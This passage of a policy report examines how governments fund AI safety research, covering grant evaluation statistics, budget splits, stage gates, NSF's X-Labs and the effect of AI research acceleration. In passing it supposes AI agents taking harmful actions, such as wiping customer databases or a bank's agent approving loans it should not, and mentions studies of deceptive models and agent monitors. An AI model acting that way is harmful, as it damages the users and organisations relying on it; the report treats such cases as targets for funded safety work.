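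The funder needs figures from the developer to estimate the size of that effect. Suppose the developer's agents carry out a million tasks a month and do something harmful in 100 of them. The developer's old checks caught 60 of these, and with the monitor it catches 75. If the developer would otherwise have built something equally good six months later, the grant prevented 15 harmful actions a month for six months, or 90 in total, at a cost of £5,000 each. That would be good value if the agents would have wiped customers' databases, but not if they would only have deleted test files.

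The mathematical project may still be worth more. It might have proved that a popular method of supervision can't work for very capable systems, leading two companies to stop relying on that method. A count of tools or users wouldn't show this, but an evaluator could discover it by asking the companies why they changed course. After a few rounds, a funder that rewarded only adoption would receive mostly proposals for small tools.

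### Finding out whether a scheme worked

A funder can compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, as the studies of American energy start-ups and Polish consortia did. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied this method to academic grants and found that a standard grant from the American NIH, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many losing applicants found money elsewhere. An AI safety funder would have the same difficulty if a philanthropist funded the applicants it narrowly rejected. The study would then measure how much a grant adds beyond the next best source of money, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to fund more rounds.

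A partial lottery among close proposals would give clearer evidence. How much could a funder learn from a round like the Alignment Project's, with 800 applications, 101 shortlisted and 60 funded? Suppose it checks three years later whether each lead researcher still works on AI safety, and about half of them do. With *n*₁ winners and *n*₂ losers, the smallest difference that a study would detect four times out of five is roughly

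2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

| Comparison | Winners | Losers | Smallest difference it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals closest to the funding line | 15 | 15 | 51 percentage points |
| Random draw among 50 middle-ranked proposals | 30 | 20 | 40 points |
| Random draw among all 101 on the shortlist | 60 | 41 | 28 points |

The top row is optimistic because a study at the funding line must also account for better proposals getting better scores. Even if the funder drew grantees at random from the whole shortlist, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 36% to 64%. To detect a rise from 45% to 55%, it would have to repeat the draw among 50 proposals about 17 times.

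Rare successes are even harder to interpret. If developers adopted tools from seven of the 101 shortlisted projects, and six of those seven had won grants, that would be weak evidence for the scheme. Even if the grants made no difference, there would be about a 14% chance that at least six of the seven were among the 60 winners.

One round can't settle whether the grants worked, but several countries could agree on the same few outcome measures and combine their results. A funder can also use all 800 applicants to test an inexpensive intervention, such as written feedback. If it sent two pages of feedback to a random 400 of them, it could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between the two groups in the share still working on AI safety later.

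The funder has to prepare for all of this before the call opens. It has to keep every applicant's score, fix the outcome measures in advance and get permission to contact rejected applicants years later. It also needs a single ranking, which the Alignment Project's rules made difficult by letting each donor add its own scores.

No government appears to have published an evaluation of this kind for an AI safety scheme. The closest documents are the final reviews of the American programmes on explainable AI and hidden triggers. Both describe the findings frankly, but people involved in the programmes helped write them, and neither has a comparison group of unfunded teams.

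### Warning signs, and why stopping is hard

A failing project rarely misses a report. The earlier signs are usually small:

- The team reports meetings and plans where it used to report results.
- It has spent much less than expected, often because it hasn't hired anyone.
- The intended user sends a more junior person to each meeting, then nobody.
- The team compares its method only with weak alternatives, or keeps postponing the outside test.
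- A new general-purpose model can already do what the project is trying to build.

None of these proves that a project has failed, least of all in basic research, where a negative result can be useful. The funder should ask what the team expects to learn with the remaining money, and should worry if the answer hasn't changed in six months.

Suppose a team has spent £270,000 of its £450,000 when its monitor fails an independent test. The £270,000 is gone, so the decision whether to continue should depend only on what the remaining £180,000 could achieve. In practice, the official who chose the project may want to give it one more chance, and a minister may have praised it in a speech. The university has contracts with its staff, and a doctoral student may lose three years' work. These pressures make it much easier to approve a revised timetable than to end the project.

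Funders can make it easier to stop a project by agreeing the conditions for stopping at the start and having someone other than the project's original champion lead the review. In this example, three months' notice for two researchers at £5,000 a month each would cost £30,000, leaving £150,000 for other work. The funder should also pay for the few weeks the team needs to write up what went wrong, so that other groups don't seek funding to try the same thing.

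## Dividing a budget across the tiers and moving projects between them

Suppose a government has a budget of £100 million for AI safety and security research over five years, which is less than the £120 million that AISI alone received in October 2026. Real schemes show what this budget would buy.

### What £100 million buys

Some of the budget has to pay for administration, evaluation and computing. Twelve officials at £100,000 a year each, including pensions and office space, cost £6 million over five years. Independent tests and later evaluation cost another £3 million. Computing costs £11 million, enough for about 620 experiments like the £17,700 study of deceptive models costed earlier. That leaves £80 million for awards. The table shows what this would buy if the government spent it all on one tier, at $1.34 to the pound.

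| Tier | Real award used as the price | In pounds | Awards from £80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Average grant in the Alignment Project | £450,000 | 177 |
| Collaborative prototyping | First-cycle cap in AI Forge, $1.5 million | £1.12 million | 71 |
| Product development | Indian ceiling for a stress-testing tool, ₹1 crore | £90,000 | 888 |
| Mission programme | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 1, with £21 million left over |

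The figure of 888 product awards depends on Indian salaries. A ₹1 crore award pays about five people for a year. Paying the same team £60,000 each would raise the cost of an award to about £335,000, so the same budget would fund 238 awards in a country with British wages.

A mission the size of Safeguarded AI would take nearly three-quarters of the award money. A government with this budget could instead run a smaller mission for £20 million, the same amount as ARIA's cybersecurity call.

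### Three ways to split the money

The right split depends on what the country already has. These are starting points for three kinds of country, with the number of awards each split would fund at the prices above.

| | Has frontier AI companies | Strong universities, no frontier company | Mainly uses imported models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | £20m (44 grants) | £45m (100 grants) | £9m (20 grants) |
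| Collaborative prototyping | £28m (25 projects) | £20m (17 projects) | £14m (12 projects) |
| Product development | £5m (55 awards) | £9m (100 awards) | £18m (200 awards) |
| Follow-on money and purchases | £7m | £6m | £39m |
| Mission programme | £20m (one small mission) | None | None |

A country with frontier companies has an advantage because its researchers can work with the engineers who train the models, so prototyping gets the largest share. Product development gets little, since the companies will build most of the tools their own customers want. The country gives up breadth in basic research. Its 44 grants over five years are fewer than the Alignment Project made in one round, so it will have few alternatives if today's methods fail. The split depends on the companies' cooperation, so the government should get their promises of access in writing before it commits the £28 million.

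The second country puts more than half its award money into grants, because theory and experiments on open-weight models don't need a company's permission. Britain, which does have frontier research on its soil, has used a similar argument for AI research in general. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes a government that knows it can't match big technology companies on money or computing power. The second country gives up a mission project and most of its chances to test ideas on the best closed models. Some of the people it trains will take jobs with companies abroad. Their published research stays available to everyone, but the country loses experts who could have advised its regulators.

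A country that imports its models has little say in how companies train them, but it can decide which ones its hospitals and ministries use. It needs tests in its languages and for its public services. In the table, it funds 200 product awards, or 40 a year, about three times the 13 projects India approved from two rounds. Funding many more would produce tools faster than public agencies could try them, so the largest share of the budget pays for adapting, buying and maintaining the ones that work. At ₹20 lakh (£18,000) a year per agency, £30 million would let about 330 agencies run one tool each for all five years.

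This country gives up most of its influence on the science. Four basic research grants a year can't sustain a research community, so the country will rely on researchers abroad to discover which failures it should test for. It might do better to put the £9 million into another country's fund on condition that its own researchers can apply, as Canada did with the Alignment Project. Its agencies will also find faults that only the foreign supplier can fix. They can refuse to buy the model, but that threat is weak if every ministry already depends on the model.

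### The gap between prototype and product

A prototype project ends with a demonstration, while a product scheme usually starts with a firm that has a buyer. In between, somebody has to rewrite the research code, get it through a security review and teach the first users to run it. Neither scheme pays for this work, and many good prototypes never get past this gap, which investors call the "valley of death".

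The timing of funding calls makes the problem worse. Suppose a monitor for AI agents works in a trial that ends in September. The next product call opens in January and closes in March, and the funder takes eight months to decide, as IndiaAI did in its second round. The money arrives 14 months after the trial ends. Keeping three people for that long at £5,000 a month each costs £210,000, which few universities will pay without a guarantee. The people who understand the code take other jobs, and new staff paid from the product grant have to work out what they did.

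#### Reserving follow-on money

Besides holding back part of each project's budget, a funder can reserve money for a whole group of prototypes before they start. The country with frontier companies has £7 million reserved for its 25 prototypes. The funder can promise a decision within 30 days because it doesn't have to open a new competition. If eight prototypes find a user, each can have £875,000, but if only three do, more than £4 million is left. The funder needs permission to move that money to another tier, or it will be tempted to spend it on a prototype that has no user.

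An American quantum programme has no firm reserve for its building stage, so its teams are preparing for work that might not happen. Five teams will each receive $4 million over two years to refine their designs and prepare to build them, bringing the number of design projects to nine (MeriTalk, 2026). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) will choose the first teams to start building only if Congress provides the money (NSF, 2026). Most governments budget year by year and can't avoid this risk completely, but a ministry can at least commit the follow-on money in the same decision that funds the prototypes.

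#### Naming an adopter

A funder can also require a named user before a prototype starts. NSF supports a competition of this kind on making AI more efficient. According to NSF, projects can receive up to $3.5 million each, teams are expected to work closely with "deployment partners", and only projects with measurable impact continue to receive funding.

The adopter of a safety tool should also say in advance what it will do if the tool reveals a problem. A bank that agrees to try a monitor may be less keen once the monitor reveals that the bank's own AI agent has been approving loans it shouldn't. Requiring a named adopter also narrows the work to one organisation's needs, so the requirement is better for prototypes than for earlier-stage research.

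#### Keeping the same official

When a project moves to a new scheme, it usually gets a new official, who has only the final report. The report may omit that the trial nearly failed because of one slow database, or that the project's main supporter at the partner company has left. An official who follows a project from the laboratory to its first customer knows these things, and can also send the project back to an earlier stage. If a prototype fails because nobody understands why the method works, a £100,000 grant for more basic research may help more than another year of engineering.

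At each gate, someone less attached to the project should decide whether it continues. Two officials should know each project, because few civil servants stay in one post for five years.

NSF says its Project Triad links three whole quantum programmes so that it can drop ideas that aren't ready and move the best ones from laboratory to market. An AI safety funder could similarly link its prototype and product schemes by giving them one timetable and one application form.

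### What a stage gate saves

A stage gate lets a funder spend a little before deciding whether to spend a lot. The figures below are illustrative, but the method works for any project.

Suppose a project costs £10 million and has a 10% chance of success. A funder that pays for ten such projects can expect one success for its £100 million.

Now suppose the funder spends £1 million first and then reviews the results. The review passes 90% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. Of all projects,

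- 10% × 90% = 9% are good and pass;
- 90% × 20% = 18% are bad and pass.

So 27% of projects each receive the remaining £9 million, and the expected cost per project is £1 million + 0.27 × £9 million = £3.43 million. Because 9% of projects now succeed, the cost per success is £3.43 million ÷ 0.09, or about £38 million. The funder loses one in ten good projects but cuts the cost per success by more than 60%.

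In general, if the full project costs *C*, the first stage costs *s*, the chance of success is *p*, and the gate passes a share *t* of good projects and *f* of bad ones, a success costs

[*s* + (*C* − *s*)(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)] / *pt*.

A gate helps only if the projects it passes are more likely to succeed than the ones it stops. If it passes half the projects at random, the expected cost per project is £1 million + 0.5 × £9 million = £5.5 million, but only 5% of projects succeed. Each success then costs an average of £110 million, which is worse than having no gate, because the funder has paid for first stages without learning which projects to continue.

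Waiting for the decision also costs money. If the review takes six months and keeping the team together costs £100,000 a month, the wait adds £600,000 to the cost of every project, including those that fail the review. Some good projects may also come too late, because companies have switched to models on which the tool doesn't work. One row of the table covers the case where this happens to a fifth of the good projects.

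| | Expected cost per project | Chance of a useful success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | £10m | 10% | £100m |
| Good gate, immediate decision | £3.43m | 9% | £38m |
| Good gate, six-month wait | £4.03m | 9% | £45m |
| The same wait, and a fifth of successes come too late | £4.03m | 7.2% | £56m |
| Gate that passes half of everything, immediate decision | £5.5m | 5% | £110m |

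A slow review gate is still much better than none. The delay would have to ruin 55% of the good projects before the funder did better by paying for everything at the start. But the delay raises the cost per success from £38 million to £56 million, and the funder can avoid most of the delay by holding the review while the team is still working.

A low cost per success can mislead a funder that has few projects to choose from. Suppose a stricter gate passes only 60% of good projects and 5% of bad ones. A success then costs £32 million, compared with £38 million under the more generous gate. But to spend a budget of £100 million, the funder would have to start 51 projects under the strict gate and only 29 under the generous one. If only 29 ideas are worth starting, the strict gate produces 1.7 successes on average and leaves £44 million unspent, while the generous one produces 2.6. In a small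 field like AI safety, the generous gate is probably the better choice.

The calculation works best for prototypes and missions, where £1 million can buy a test that a bad project is likely to fail. In theoretical research, a promising project and a hopeless one may look the same after nine months. A gate at that point would select projects almost at random, so the funder would do better to make smaller grants and let the projects finish.

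No AI safety funder appears to have published figures on how accurate its gates are. A funder could measure this by letting a few randomly chosen rejected projects continue and checking how many succeed. This would be too expensive for £10 million projects but affordable for product awards of £90,000.

### How NSF's X-Labs use a small first phase

NSF's X-Labs initiative applies the same idea to very large awards. It funds full-time teams working outside the usual university and company laboratories. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years. Its first five topics cover scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biology and the physical limits of computing. None is AI safety, but the initiative's rules are still useful to anyone designing an AI safety mission.

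In its call for proposals, NSF divides the funding into phases:

1. Phase 0 lasts 9 to 12 months and pays each team up to $1.5 million to prepare.
2. A "go/no go" review decides which teams continue. Only Phase 0 teams can enter Phase 1.
3. Phase 1 lasts 24 to 36 months and pays up to $50 million a year.
4. After another review, the best teams can go on to Phase 2, whose length varies.

For the first topic, NSF planned to begin Phase 0 in November 2026, start the review in June 2027 and begin Phase 1 that August. The review takes place in the last two months of the nine-month Phase 0, while the team is still funded by its first award, so this schedule avoids most of the waiting cost calculated above.

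At the maximum rates, the first phase costs 1% of a three-year Phase 1, compared with 10% in the worked example. A cheaper first phase can be less accurate without raising the cost per success. If the first stage of the £10 million project cost £100,000, a success would still cost £38 million even if the gate passed 27% of bad projects instead of 20%.

NSF's Phase 0 review may be weak on technical questions, however. Every team must produce plans for governance, intellectual property, security and the next phase's milestones, but technical milestones are optional. A team with a good plan and an idea that won't work could pass. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, says that teams should also make some technical progress in those nine months and take NSF "from disbelief to doubt". An AI safety funder should require this by naming one experiment that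 every team has to complete before the review.

Each team must also submit a small, a medium and a large budget for Phase 1 and explain what the extra money would achieve. Other funders could easily copy this requirement. A funder that sees only one budget can accept it or guess how much to cut, but with three it might find that half the money would buy most of the result.

In Phase 1, NSF pays teams for two kinds of milestone. Payments for regular reports cover a team's basic operations. Larger payments are for measurable technical progress, and NSF makes them only after accepting the evidence. NSF expects even good teams to miss some of these technical targets, and teams can ask to renegotiate them when the technology changes. Teams therefore have less reason to propose easy milestones than they would under a contract that counted every missed target as a failure.

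Teams get unusual freedom in return. They must control their own hiring, spending and intellectual property without needing a parent institution's approval, and make decisions "in days not weeks". Russell described the aim as betting on teams instead of projects. For example, a team that monitors AI agents could drop a method the week a new model defeats it.

In December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to make its first Phase 0 awards to seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. These awards will total at most $10.5 million. If all seven teams received the maximum in Phase 1, they would use up the entire $1.5 billion budget in a little over four years, leaving nothing for the other four topics. The budget covers only ten maximum-size three-year awards, so NSF will have to reject most teams after Phase 0 or pay them far less than the limit.

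According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, NSF had not yet written the Phase 1 selection criteria when proposals were due in July, though it had promised to give them to teams by the start of Phase 0. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) reports that other critics worry about public accountability, and that the economist Pierre Azoulay doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent laboratories. The paper still supports X-Labs, noting that the initiative takes only about 2% of NSF's research budget and builds on smaller laboratories that philanthropists have funded with good early results.

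X-Labs has produced no results yet, so its phases can be borrowed as a design but are unproven. A safety version would also need different rules about what it can fund. NSF excludes proposals that mainly build a testbed, but a shared environment where outsiders can attack AI agents may be what a safety mission should build first.

### How the pace of AI affects the length of awards

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so plans go out of date sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

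In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the £100 million budget started in April 2027, that date would fall at the end of its first year. A three-year project starting at the same time would have two years left, and an automated researcher might by then be able to do some of its planned tasks in an afternoon.

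The mix of costs is also changing. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices, and OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 in November. Over 220 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about £390,000, nearly as much as an average Alignment Project grant. At that rate, the £11 million for computing in the invented budget would support 28 researchers for one year. Academics don't have to work as OpenAI does, and cheaper models will do for many tasks. But a funder that fixes the split between salaries and computing for three years will probably get it wrong, so it should let teams move money between the two without asking permission.

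More automated labour won't speed up every part of research equally. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about what might happen if AI took over all their colleagues' work. The interviews suggested that computing for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. People also remain a bottleneck. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A public funder should therefore expect to need more computing per researcher, and researchers who are good at choosing questions and spotting wrong answers.

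Short awards and frequent calls both help a funder react to all this. With one call a year, a researcher with a new idea waits six months on average before applying. If the decision then takes ten weeks, the total wait is more than eight months. A deadline every three months cuts the total to less than four months, and a rolling call, which is always open, cuts it to ten weeks.

Under rolling calls, reviewers see proposals one at a time and have to guess whether something better will arrive next month, so early applicants may use up the money. Quarterly deadlines are a good compromise for prototypes and products, because reviewers can still compare proposals side by side.

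Awards that support people and theory need to last longer. A doctoral student can't finish a thesis on a series of one-year awards, and an economist with a permanent post has little reason to learn a new field for nine months of funding. Theory also goes out of date more slowly than most work, although an AI system might find a proof before the researcher does. If funders shortened every award to match the release of new models, they would drive away the researchers whose work depends least on those models.

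The three-year awards discussed earlier for basic research, which fund people instead of projects, avoid much of this conflict. For a prototype, a funder could pay for nine to twelve months and set aside money for follow-on work.

The pace of AI also affects when to spend. If the cost of running an experiment halves every year, £1 million will buy eight times as many experiments in year four as in year one. That is a reason to postpone large, routine studies that AI agents will soon run cheaply. The savings don't justify delaying a monitor for systems that companies are already selling, because it can't prevent accidents that happen before it is ready.

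The government should also avoid fixing the split between tiers for all five years. If it spent the £80 million evenly, it would use £32 million in the first two years and could then reconsider how to divide the remaining £48 million, less whatever it had already promised to researchers on longer awards. By then the university country might have a frontier company, or the importing country might find that a foreign supplier already provides the tests it was planning to buy.
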